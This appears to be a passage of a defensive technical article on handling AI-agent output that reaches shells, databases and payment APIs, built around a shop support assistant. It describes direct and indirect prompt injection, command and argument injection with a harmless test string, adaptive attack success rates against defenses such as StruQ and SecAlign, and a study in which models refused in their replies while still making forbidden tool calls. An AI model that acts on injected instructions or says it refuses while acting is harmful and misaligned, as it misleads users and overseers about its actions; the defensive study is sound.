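# When an AI agent's output is executed: securing shell commands, database queries and API calls written by a model

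## How model output becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model inside an ordinary program, called the harness, that carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. The model only produces text. The harness reads that text and runs any tool named in it, which may start a program on a server, query a database or send a request to another company's service. The shell, database or service that acts on the text is called the receiving system. A model's output can therefore delete a file or move money, and how safe that is depends largely on what happens to the text before it reaches the receiving system.

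An online shop might let customers type questions to a support assistant. The assistant has tools to search the server's log files (where the shop's software records errors), query the order database, and issue refunds through a payment company. This is an ordinary setup. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, includes refunds for lost orders among its first examples of what a tool might do.

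### From token to effect

A customer writes that Tuesday's payment failed with the message "declined; retry later" and asks what went wrong. The harness sends this to the model along with the developer's instructions and a description of each tool. The model generates its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and a few of them determine whether the answer is a reply or an action. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, each message the model writes opens with a header (OpenAI, 2025). If the header assigns the message to the "final" channel, the text is meant for the user. If the header names a function as recipient, the message is a tool call, and a special token at its end signals that generation should stop and the function should run.

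The body of a tool call is usually JSON, a plain notation for named fields. Here it might be:

```
{"name": "search_logs",
 "input": {"phrase": "declined; retry later", "day": "2026-12-01"}}
```

The format of a call can be enforced while the model is generating it. Developers can describe the JSON they want in the prompt, but OpenAI warns that a description only influences the model. To guarantee the format, the software must enforce a grammar as it picks each token, which OpenAI offers for its hosted models as "strict mode". Strict mode ensures that a field declared as a string will contain a string and that no field will be missing, but it does not check the string's contents.

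Next the harness parses the call. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The developer's code extracts the name and the arguments, runs the matching function and sends back the result. (Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers.) Every other action therefore passes through code that the shop wrote or installed, and that code can reject a tool name that is not on its list, a date in the future or a phrase ten thousand characters long. This is called validation, which means checking that output has an allowed form and content and rejecting it otherwise. A refusal goes back to the model as an error message, and according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the company's model Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections. A validation rule therefore has to hold against several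 attempts at the same action, each informed by the last error.

The tool's handler, the function that carries out the tool call, then builds the input for the receiving system. Suppose the developer took a shortcut and had the handler join the name of a search program, the phrase and the name of the log file into one line of text for the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a server. A sink is the point where code passes such a string to something that executes or interprets it. Just before the sink, while the pieces are still separate, the shop's code can distinguish the model's characters from the developer's. It can therefore validate the phrase once more or encode it, which means writing it so that the shell reads it as data and never as syntax. Once the pieces are joined, the code can no longer tell which characters came from the model.

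The shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another, so it ends the search command there and then tries to run a program called "retry". No such program exists, so the customer gets a confusing answer and no harm is done. But the server has still treated part of a customer's complaint as a command, and someone could have deliberately worded the complaint to name a program that does exist.

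Every action runs under some credential. The log search runs with the rights of the operating-system account that the assistant's server uses, the order lookup uses the database login that the developer configured, and a refund uses the shop's own key at the payment company. The customer holds none of these credentials. At this point, the receiving system can check whether the caller may perform this action on this object, which is called authorisation. The operating system can also confine the process in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions it can reach. Neither control depends on the text having been interpreted correctly earlier.

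The harness then passes the log lines to the model, which may reply to the customer or make another tool call. This repeats until the model produces output without a tool call.

### The same sentence on a screen and at a sink

Whether a piece of text is dangerous depends on how its recipient interprets it. In a chat window, the semicolon in "declined; retry later" is only punctuation, and so is an apostrophe. In SQL, the query language of most databases, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, so a customer called O'Brien can accidentally break a badly built order search. A person may or may not click a web address on a screen, but code that fetches addresses will open the connection from inside the shop's network.

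When a model's output is shown on a screen, the person reading it can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas an interpreter runs any output that parses.

Showing a model's output on a screen can also trigger an action, unless the display only shows the characters and does nothing else with them. A browser executes any script in a page, so a chat window that inserts the model's text into a page unencoded is a sink. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the best-known list of risks in this field, reports that the list now counts two more kinds of display as sinks. The first is terminals and code editors, which may obey control sequences hidden in the text they show. The second is chat clients that automatically load images or other resources that an answer refers to. An attacker can have private data written into the address such a client requests.

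### Where bad output comes from

A customer can type text meant to make the assistant refund an order that does not qualify. This is prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that makes it act against the intentions of its user or developer. The injection is direct when the user supplies the text.

Third-party text the model has read is less obvious and often worse, because the person it harms may be an honest user who asked an ordinary question. The shop's logs contain fragments of what strangers have sent to its web server, and its database holds delivery notes and product reviews. When a log search returns a line that somebody wrote to look like an instruction, the model reads it in the same conversation where it chooses its next tool call. Security people call this indirect prompt injection. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in that same list from OWASP, a nonprofit that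 publishes free guidance on application security, adds that the injection can also come from a compromised tool whose output the model reads or from another compromised agent.

Prompt injection works because a model, unlike a shell or database, has no grammar that separates commands from data. Developer instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results all arrive as one stream of tokens, and Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a vendor guide, notes that no enforced boundary separates them. The gpt-oss format labels each message with a role and ranks the roles from system messages down to tool output, but the ranking describes how the model behaves when instructions conflict and is not enforced by a parser.

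The third source is the model's own mistakes, which need no attacker. Models make things up, and are more likely to do so when the prompt is poorly written or the model is weak. OWASP lists this first among its common triggers. The assistant may swap two digits in an order number, or omit the condition that restricts a query to one customer. In a chat, the customer might notice the wrong answer. At a sink, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", according to the 2026 edition, as quoted by Invicti.

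A filter that looks for malicious text won't catch this third source, an honest mistake, because there is no malicious text to find. The receiving system receives the same tool call whether a thief, a poisoned log line or a plain error produced it. It can't distinguish these cases, but it doesn't need to if it checks the action itself.

### Value, operation, program

What a check can look like depends on how much of the executed text the model wrote. Executed output comes in three shapes.

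A value is data placed in a fixed template. For example, the developer writes a query that fetches an order and leaves a gap for the order number, which the model fills. Because the developer knows the structure beforehand, the defence can be exact, accepting only text in the form of an order number and keeping that text from changing the query's structure. A parameterised query prevents such changes by fixing the structure first and sending the values separately, so the database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as part of the name.

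To request an operation, the model chooses a defined function and supplies its arguments. For a refund, it picks the refund function and supplies an order number and an amount. A bad refund call may contain a real order number and a sensible amount, leaving nothing for an encoder to fix. The order may belong to another customer or may already have been refunded, and only a system with access to order and customer records can detect that. Developers can remove some of the risk before any check runs. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments they already know. If the customer has selected an order from a menu, for example, the application's code should supply the order number, and the refund function should not take it as an argument. OpenAI recommends this to make function calls more reliable, but it also prevents malicious text from getting the model to name another customer's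 order in the call, because the function has no argument for an order number.

A program is complete code in the language of the system that receives it. For example, when a manager asks the assistant which products drew the most refunds in November, the model writes the whole SQL query. It might also write an entire shell command to search the logs. Encoding doesn't help here, because a program encoded as data would no longer run. The shop can instead inspect the code before executing it, execute it under an account with few permissions, or execute it in a sandbox. All of these are harder to get right than a parameterised query.

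Developers accept output in the form of a program partly because nobody can write a function in advance for every question a manager might ask. Model providers also design tools that encourage it. Anthropic publishes a ready-made definition of a tool that runs shell commands, and says that Claude calls it more reliably than a home-made equivalent because training included that exact definition. OpenAI's "custom tools" accept free text in place of JSON.

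The shapes can also nest. The harness receives the log search as an operation with a phrase as its argument, and when the handler puts that phrase into a command line, the phrase becomes a value. Developers can often move a task from one shape to another. OWASP gives the example of an application that needs to write output to a file. A tool that runs shell commands could do this, but it could also do anything else a shell can. A tool that only writes files turns the program into an operation, and the model can no longer express most of the actions that could cause harm.

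### OWASP's definition and the neighbouring flaw

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the flaw as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it passes to other components. The 2026 edition keeps the entry but ranks it last of ten. Whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so passing the output along unchecked resembles "providing users indirect access to additional functionality". Its examples include output that goes straight into a shell, SQL that runs without parameters, and file paths built from model output. In one scenario, a general-purpose chatbot passes its response unvalidated to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

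The first recommendation is to "treat the model as any other user" and validate everything it sends to backend functions. Others follow from it: encode output for its destination, use parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output, and log model output to detect unusual patterns. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition, Steve Wilson, the list's founder, gave much the same advice for agents: assume the AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

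The rule that a model should be treated like any other user is sound, but it doesn't specify which user. An ordinary user has one account and one set of rights, whereas an assistant's output may be influenced by the customer, a product reviewer and a stranger whose text ended up in the logs. When validating output, it is prudent to trust the model only as much as the least trustworthy person whose text it has read. Parameterising queries also has limits, because parameters only stop values from changing a query's fixed structure, and there is no fixed structure when the model writes the whole query. In one OWASP scenario, a user of a chat feature asks for a query that deletes every table. Parameterisation would not stop that query, so somebody has to decide whether it may run.

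OWASP lists excessive agency separately from improper output handling and traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Improper output handling means insufficient scrutiny of what the model wrote, while excessive agency means that the model's output could do damage because the system around it allowed too much. In the shop, inserting a search phrase directly into a shell command is improper output handling. Letting a log-search tool connect with an account that can also change files is excessive agency, even if the handler encodes every phrase correctly. The two categories can overlap. One of OWASP's examples of excessive functionality is a tool meant to run a single shell command that fails to block others, which a reviewer could also classify as improper output handling. Serious failures usually involve both faults, and fixing one does not fix the other.

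### Older weaknesses with a new author

Most of the flaws that can occur at a sink had names before language models existed. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaw types that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains, has long-standing entries for the ones that matter most to the shop.

| Entry | What goes wrong | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-78, OS command injection | Text meant as data changes a shell command or adds one | The semicolon in a log phrase starts a second command |
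| CWE-88, argument injection | A program reads a value as one of its own options | A search phrase that begins with a hyphen changes how the search program behaves |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | Text meant as data becomes part of a query's structure | An apostrophe in a surname ends the quoted value early |
| CWE-918, server-side request forgery | Outside text picks the address a server connects to | A refund request built from model output goes to a machine inside the shop's network |

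In 2024 MITRE's working group on AI added an entry, CWE-1426, for products that use a generative AI component and do not sufficiently validate its output against their security, content or privacy policy. MITRE discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under this entry. It asks them to look for the root cause first and points them to older entries: CWE-78 for operating-system commands, CWE-94 for model output that goes directly into something that executes code, and CWE-116 for output that the product should have encoded but did not.

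Many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection look to MITRE like typical injection flaws, except that the hostile input arrives through a model. MITRE compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which hostile text first enters a database, where it does no harm. Different code later reads the text, assumes it is safe because it came from the application's own database, and inserts it into a query. In the vulnerabilities MITRE describes, the model takes the database's place. They are harder to test for because a model rewrites what it read instead of returning it unchanged, and may write something else the next time.

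*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, sorts the flaws differently. It matches improper output handling to missing encoding (CWE-116) and to the unsafe rebuilding of program objects from received data (CWE-502), and it groups SQL and code injection with prompt injection. This grouping follows how the attacker gets in. It is less useful for someone repairing the shop's order search, because the apostrophe in O'Brien breaks the query even without an attacker, and the repair belongs in the query.

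Analysts have still used the new entry. *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in GCVE's public vulnerability database, lists three records that cite CWE-1426, the latest a security-feature bypass in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code from November 2025. Another record that GCVE files under the entry concerns Mattermost, a workplace chat program. Several versions did not restrict which domains the model could ask the software to contact, so a logged-in user could use prompt injection to extract data from servers the victim could reach. Following MITRE's advice, an analyst would classify this flaw by the missing limit on destinations rather than as CWE-1426. That weakness is closely related to CWE-918, and a developer can fix it without changing the model.

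According to MITRE, developers may introduce the weakness during design or coding because they rely heavily on input filtering and the model's own training, and assume that these work better than they do.

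## What checks on the prompt can and cannot do

The input filters and model training that MITRE mentions are prompt-level checks, which act on what the model reads or on the instructions and training that shape its behaviour. Developers commonly use five kinds, each covering a different stage between a customer's message and an action.

| Check | What it works on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | The model's choice of what to write | Whether the model obeyed this time |
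| Input filter | A message or document before the model reads it | Everything the model writes afterwards |
| Trained refusal | Requests that resemble the harmful ones in training | Harmless-looking requests and honest mistakes |
| Classifier that reads the conversation | Messages, tool results and sometimes the proposed tool call | What the handler does with the arguments |
| Security warning in a tool description | The model's choice of tool and arguments | The handler's code |

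None of them covers the string that reaches the sink. In the shop, the semicolon in "declined; retry later" becomes dangerous only when the handler builds the command line, and by then all five checks have run. A more careful developer could write a handler that passes the same phrase safely, and the tool call would look identical. A handler can also add text that the model never wrote. If it looks up the customer's surname and inserts it into a query, the apostrophe in O'Brien reaches the database without passing through the model at all. (A person or a second model can review the finished command, but that is a different control.)

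### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces injection flaws back to the payphone. Early phones signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voice, so a caller could imitate the tone with the right toy whistle and make free calls. Telephone companies fixed this by moving signals to a separate channel. Parameterised queries apply the same fix to SQL by keeping data separate from the command.

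Prompt injection has no repair like the one for SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous. A database engine handles instructions and values differently, so a developer can make it keep them apart. A language model handles all text the same way, by predicting the next token from everything so far. Detecting injections, marking outside text as data and training the model to favour its instructions all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

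*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes the problem formally. The developer's trusted text *s* and the untrusted text *u* form one sequence, *s*‖*u*. A single function *E* turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers the model computes with. The word "refund" gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The model then maps the whole sequence to probabilities over possible actions, including tool calls.

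A second difference would remain even with better engineering. In a query, the developer knows beforehand which part is the value, but *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same message can be data in one context and an instruction in another. For example, a delivery note might read "leave it with the neighbour at number 9". If a manager asks the assistant to list this week's notes, that sentence is data. If the manager asks it to arrange deliveries as customers have requested, the assistant has to act on it. A rule that outside text never counts as an instruction would make the second task impossible.

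David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a model they can only reduce the likelihood of it being tricked and the damage that results. He advises putting the effort into deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and reconsidering whether to use a model at all where the remaining risk is too high. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues also call prompt-level filtering fragile, after recording attack success rates of 41% to 84% on 2025 versions of two coding assistants.

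### StruQ and its successors

StruQ was an early attempt to give a model something close to a parameterised query. Its front end takes the developer's prompt and the outside data as separate inputs and puts reserved delimiter tokens between them. It also strips those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. Chen and colleagues then trained models to ignore extra instructions placed in the data. On Llama and Mistral models, every hand-written attack they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time. The strongest automatically optimised attack succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97% without StruQ.

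Those two results show where the analogy with SQL fails. The front end is ordinary code, and it separates its two inputs as strictly as a database interface does. A database then never runs the value in a parameterised query as a command, but the model has only learned to keep the inputs separate, so it does so most of the time rather than always.

Later results for this approach have been mixed. *SecAlign* (2024) trained models to prefer answering the real request over answering the planted one, and optimised attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against it as against StruQ. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the reported rates for both systems came mainly from tests with a single injected prompt, a request to print a fixed phrase. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues used knowledge of the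 model's weights to attack both defences, with success rates of up to 70%.

SecAlign also made agents worse at completing tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to a large Llama model, and the share of tasks the model completed in a web-navigation benchmark fell from 62.2% to 45.9%. One cause was that the training examples always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent is often the user's request. Varying the position and training on the model's own answers raised the score to 59.5%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the revised method cut attack success from 14.7% to 1.9%. The team describes this as an initial step.

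Later designs change the embedding itself. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a learned vector for the privilege level *h* of each token *x*:

```
E_final(x) = E_token(x) + E_level(h)
```

This addition gives "refund" in a log line different numbers from "refund" in the developer's instructions, which answers the objection that the embedding carries no label. How the model uses the label still depends on its training and on the harness attaching the right one. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training gives text under a privileged label more influence, so a harness that pastes a log line into a user message gives that line the user's authority.

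### Warnings in tool descriptions

Some of the best evidence for a prompt-level check concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP servers are programs that offer tools to an agent, and the model receives each tool's name, description and argument format. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7% of 1,856 tools collected from 100 servers had security guidance in their descriptions.

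Their system, SpellSmith, rewrites the tool descriptions. It uses a tool's existing name, description and argument format to estimate what sensitive operation the tool performs, which arguments could carry outside text, and which kinds of injection might follow. It adds these estimates to the description, along with a rule about which calls to reject. A second component makes the model reconsider each planned call before the harness runs it. To test both, the team wrote 792 attack prompts based on 53 reported vulnerabilities and ran them against GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

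| Text added to the description | Description only | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning matched to the tool | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A few sentences of text had large effects. In the best setting, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Oddly, the warning about the wrong flaw, in the third row, worked better than a correct but general one. Much of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious with the tool, regardless of the warning's content. The model could not have checked the warning, because it never receives the handler's code.

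Shi and colleagues report no results for legitimate requests, so their experiment does not measure how often a warier model refuses them. A model that refused every call would have scored perfectly. A shop that adopted the method would need to test whether the assistant still searches for "declined; retry later" when an honest customer asks. Shi and colleagues also report no results for attackers who adjust to the warnings.

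Still, a warning is sometimes the only quick option. The code repairs in the study changed 204 lines on average, and fixes took about 37 days to appear. Four of 41 repaired vulnerabilities remained exploitable. A company that uses someone else's MCP server often cannot rewrite its handlers, but it can change the description its own model reads.

### Refusing in words while making the call

Model makers test refusal mostly on text, which doesn't show whether a model that declines in the chat has also left the tool alone. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested this on six models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. In most scenarios the user sought data that the rules put off limits, and the rest were legitimate requests that served as controls. They ran every scenario under a neutral system prompt, under one with an added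 safety rule telling the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and under one that urged the model to use its tools. They analysed 17,420 runs in all.

Adding such a rule takes little effort, and it helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of the attack runs under the neutral prompt and in 95% with the rule. GPT-5.2 went from 31% to 73%. The other four models scored between 21% and 33% under the neutral prompt and between 38% and 64% with the rule.

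With the safety rule in place, 219 of roughly 4,500 attack runs still combined a forbidden tool call with a refusal in the final reply. The worst case was GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use, where 211 of its 266 refusals accompanied a forbidden call. In some of these runs, the model may have fetched the data, noticed that it was sensitive and declined to repeat it. That gives some protection when the tool only looks things up, but a refund has already been issued by the time the model refuses in its reply.

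The differences between models also need careful interpretation, because Claude made no tool call in 74% of the neutral runs, and those runs count as safe. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. The simulated tools had no access control and returned everything they held, so the study measures what models attempt, not what a well-defended system would have allowed. Newer models have replaced the ones tested.

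In a third of the runs, ordinary code outside the model blocked forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable drop in how often the models attempted these calls, though their sample could have missed a change of less than about ten percentage points. The blocking reduced how often personal data appeared in replies. Under the neutral prompt, the reduction was 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

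### Filters, false alarms and attackers who adapt

An input filter can fail by missing an attack or by blocking something harmless. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on web pages, most of them built around injections that a deployed browser agent had met on real sites. Each attacked page has a matching page without the injection, so a detector cannot score well by recognising suspicious topics. On the HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at the task, flagged about 14% of the clean ones, and its accuracy implies that it missed about 3.5% of the attacked ones. A small detector trained on such pairs did better, flagging 1.35% of the clean pages and missing about 2% of the attacked ones. When the same pages were converted to Markdown, a simpler text format, its false alarms rose to 7.4% and its misses to about 6%.

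The team also had fifteen models carry out a task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when asked separately to look for one. Recognising an attack and resisting it are evidently different abilities, so a separate classifier can be useful even when it is no more capable than the agent it protects.

Filters that look for known bad phrases are the weakest kind because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Rewording also defeats much more than phrase lists. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise the text after each failure, up to 64 attempts in all, success rose to between 31% and 95%. Attacks meant to change something in an application, which matter most at a sink, succeeded less often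 than attacks on the agent's answer. They succeeded 8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

The newest models withstand more attack attempts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that the most robust model they tested, with its external defences switched off, withstood adaptive attacks in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320.

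Two evaluations from June 2026 tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy outside the model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences stopped almost all fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) measured success rates against Progent of 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for an adaptive one. The second study used a single hand-written attack template, so this is only weak evidence so far that checks outside the prompt hold up better.

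### A 1% failure rate, tried 1,000 times

Suppose the shop's prompt-level checks fail once in every 100 attempts to obtain an improper refund. A 1% error rate is good as a measure of quality, since about ten of every 1,000 honest customers would get a wrong result, and staff can correct those.

Now suppose one person makes 1,000 attempts to have someone else's order refunded, and needs only one to work. If the checks fail with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

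```
1 − (1 − p)^n  =  1 − 0.99^1000  ≈  0.99996
```

The attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once by the 69th attempt. At 0.04%, the lowest rate in the tool-description study, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is still 33%. To keep that chance below 1%, the checks could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. In BrowseSafe++, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5. The formula predicts 73% after 64 attempts, but Chen and colleagues measured 31%. Injections evidently kept failing on some tasks however often the attacker tried. Against GPT-5.5, the starting rate was 0.49% and the formula predicts 27%, but they measured 65% because the attacker learned from each failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*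 (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describes a public competition with about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in which successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

The shop can also reduce *n* by locking an account after five rejected refund requests, which gives the attacker about a 5% chance at the same 1% failure rate. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine their text, producing failed calls as they do. Both measures work less well against someone who plants instructions in product reviews, because the failed calls then appear under honest customers' names.

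A refund function that compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer gives the same answer however many times a request is repeated. If it has a bug, a developer can reproduce and fix it. Prompt-level checks are still worth having in front of such a function because they reduce the number of bad calls that reach it. They matter more when the model writes a whole program, because nobody can write such a simple check for one.

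## Passing model-written values to a command-line program

The shop's log search should be easy to defend because the developer chooses the program, its options and the directory it searches, and the model supplies only values, mainly the search phrase. But developers often get this wrong. Of the 53 MCP server vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, 27 were command injection, the flaw that the semicolon in "declined; retry later" exposed. Another nine let a caller reach files outside the intended directory. Forty of the 53 arose when an agent called a tool, which is when model-written arguments reach the handler.

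### From one string to a process

The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) specifies how a shell processes a line of text. The shell splits the line into words and operators, such as the semicolon, and groups them into commands. It then expands the words, for example by replacing a variable's name with its value and a pattern such as `*.log` with the names of matching files. Next, it carries out redirections, such as sending output to a file. After these steps, it starts the program, using the first remaining word as the program's name and the others as its arguments.

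The careless handler from the earlier example might look like this in Python, with grep, a standard program that prints the lines containing a phrase:

```python
subprocess.run(f"grep {phrase} {path}", shell=True, capture_output=True)
```

A common harmless test is the phrase `declined; echo hello`, because echo only prints its arguments. The shell receives this line:

```
grep declined; echo hello /var/log/shop/2026-12-01.log
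```

The shell runs two commands. The file name is in the second, so grep has no file to search and reads its standard input, which is normally empty on a server. Then echo prints "hello" and the file name, and the harness returns that to the model as a search result.

Other ordinary characters cause trouble too:

| In the phrase | What the shell does |
|---|---|
| Space | Starts a new argument |
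| Semicolon or line break | Ends the command and starts another |
| `>` | Sends the output to a file |
| `$` | Inserts a variable's value or another command's output |
| `*` | Inserts the names of matching files |

Developers often respond by putting quotation marks around the phrase. Double quotes stop the shell from interpreting the semicolon, but not the dollar sign. If a customer writes "charged $50 twice", the shell treats `$5` as an empty variable, and grep searches for "charged 0 twice". Single quotes stop the shell from interpreting anything except another single quote, so the apostrophe in "can't pay" ends the quotation early. Python's `shlex.quote` function handles both cases for Unix shells, but developers have to remember to use it everywhere they insert a value into a shell command.

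### Starting the program from a list

The better repair is to leave the shell out:

```python
subprocess.run(["grep", phrase, path], capture_output=True)
```

Here Python asks the operating system to start grep and passes the arguments as separate strings, so they are never joined into a line that has to be split again. Parameterised queries use the same idea. Given `declined; echo hello`, grep searches for exactly those characters, including the semicolon. The Python documentation confirms that a program can safely pass any character this way, including those with a special meaning to a shell. MITRE's *CWE-88* rates separate arguments as highly effective.

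Windows is a partial exception because its function for starting a process takes a single string, so Python has to join the list using fixed quoting rules. Windows may also run a batch file through a shell even when the developer didn't ask for one, and in that case Python doesn't escape the arguments for that shell.

A shell can also be involved later. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, gives, as an example of command injection, tools that write to configuration files which a shell then executes. Such a tool may never start a process itself, so a search of its code for shell calls would find nothing.

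### When a value looks like an option

Without the shell, the phrase reaches grep intact, but grep, like most command-line programs, treats an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. If a customer asks about the entry "-20" on a statement and the model searches for it, the usual Linux version of grep interprets "-20" as a request for 20 lines of context around each match. It then uses the file name as the search phrase and searches its empty standard input, so the model finds no match and tells the customer that no such entry exists.

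Checks designed against command injection often miss argument injection, in which a program reads a supplied value as an option. In MITRE's example, a program shows the details of one file and accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in the file's name. This rule blocks semicolons and slashes but allows "-aR", which makes the program list the whole directory and everything beneath it.

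Argument injection is much more serious when a program has options that write files or start other programs. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a case in mcp-server-git, which offers git version-control operations as tools. Two of its functions passed values directly to git, so a value shaped like an option could overwrite files. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, an October 2025 post from a security company, reports that argument injection led to remote code execution (RCE) in three popular agents.

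### The "--" separator and its limits

Many programs accept two hyphens as a marker that no more options follow:

```python
["grep", "-F", "--", phrase, path]
```

Now grep searches for "-20" as text. The `-F` option makes grep match the phrase literally. Without it, grep interprets the phrase as a regular expression, a small pattern language in which a full stop matches any character.

In its chapter on utilities, The Open Group (2024) explains that applications need the `--` separator because a particular version of a program may have added options and could read a value as one of them. The standard allows programs to deviate if their descriptions mention it, and Bash Hackers' *End of Options* lists `echo` and `test` as exceptions. Even after the separator, a single hyphen can mean "read standard input" in programs that accept it as a file name. Programs outside the standard have their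 own rules, so a developer has to check each one.

In git, the `--` separator instead divides version names from file names, so placing it before a version name would make git look for a file. The fix to mcp-server-git therefore rejects any value that begins with a hyphen and then has git confirm that the value refers to a real version. The second check is stronger than a rule about characters because it tests how git interprets the value.

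Rejecting values that start with a hyphen works for order numbers and version names, which never need one. It would be a poor rule for the log search, because "-20" is a legitimate search phrase and the separator stops the program from reading it as an option.

### A narrow handler

The model may also need to control how a search runs, for example to ignore the difference between capital and small letters. Letting it write options would bring argument injection back. The handler can instead offer a yes-or-no field and add the option itself:

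```python
from datetime import date
import subprocess

def search_logs(phrase: str, day: str, ignore_case: bool = False) -> str:
    when = date.fromisoformat(day)
    if not 0 <= (date.today() - when).days <= 30:
        raise ValueError("day must be within the last 30 days")
    if not (3 <= len(phrase) <= 200 and phrase.isprintable()):
        raise ValueError("phrase must have 3 to 200 printable characters")

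    command = ["/usr/bin/grep", "-F", "-m", "50"]
    if ignore_case:
        command.append("-i")
    command += ["--", phrase, f"/var/log/shop/{when.isoformat()}.log"]
    result = subprocess.run(command, capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=10)
    return result.stdout
```

The handler first converts the day from the model's text to a date. MITRE recommends converting input to the expected type before checking its range. The handler then builds the file name from the date, not from the model's text, so a misplaced slash or hyphen in that text cannot end up in the file name.

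The phrase has to remain text, so it needs rules about length and characters. The length rule excludes an empty phrase, which would match every line. The check for printable characters excludes line breaks. grep treats a line break as the boundary between two phrases, so a phrase that ends with one would also match every line. The `-m 50` option stops the search after 50 matches, which limits what a vague phrase can return. These measures do not establish that the lines concern the customer who asked, which is a matter of authorisation.

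MITRE advises against relying only on a list of bad inputs, which will probably miss at least one. It's better to define which inputs are acceptable, and the definition has to fit the program that receives them. MITRE cites a 2016 flaw in PHPMailer, a library for sending email. PHPMailer checked that the sender's address was well formed before passing it to a mail program, but well-formed addresses can contain spaces, and the mail program treated text after a space as extra options.

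MITRE recommends decoding a value once, before validation, because a handler that decodes after the check sends the program different text from what it checked. A handler that combines several values should validate the result, because values that are harmless separately can break a rule together.

A few tasks do seem to need a shell, such as connecting two programs with a pipe so that one processes the other's output. Python can connect them itself. Alternatively, the developer can write a fixed script and pass the values to it as arguments:

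```python
script = 'grep -F -- "$1" "$2" | tail -n 20'
subprocess.run(["/bin/sh", "-c", script, "sh", phrase, path], capture_output=True)
```

This is safe because the shell identifies the operators in the script before it replaces `$1` with the model's phrase, so the phrase never becomes part of the script. The double quotes then preserve every character of the phrase, including any dollar sign.

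### Checking a file path

With a date field, the shop doesn't have to accept a file path. Some tools need one, such as a tool that opens whichever report a manager names. The handler must then confirm that the file is inside a permitted directory, and this check is easy to get wrong.

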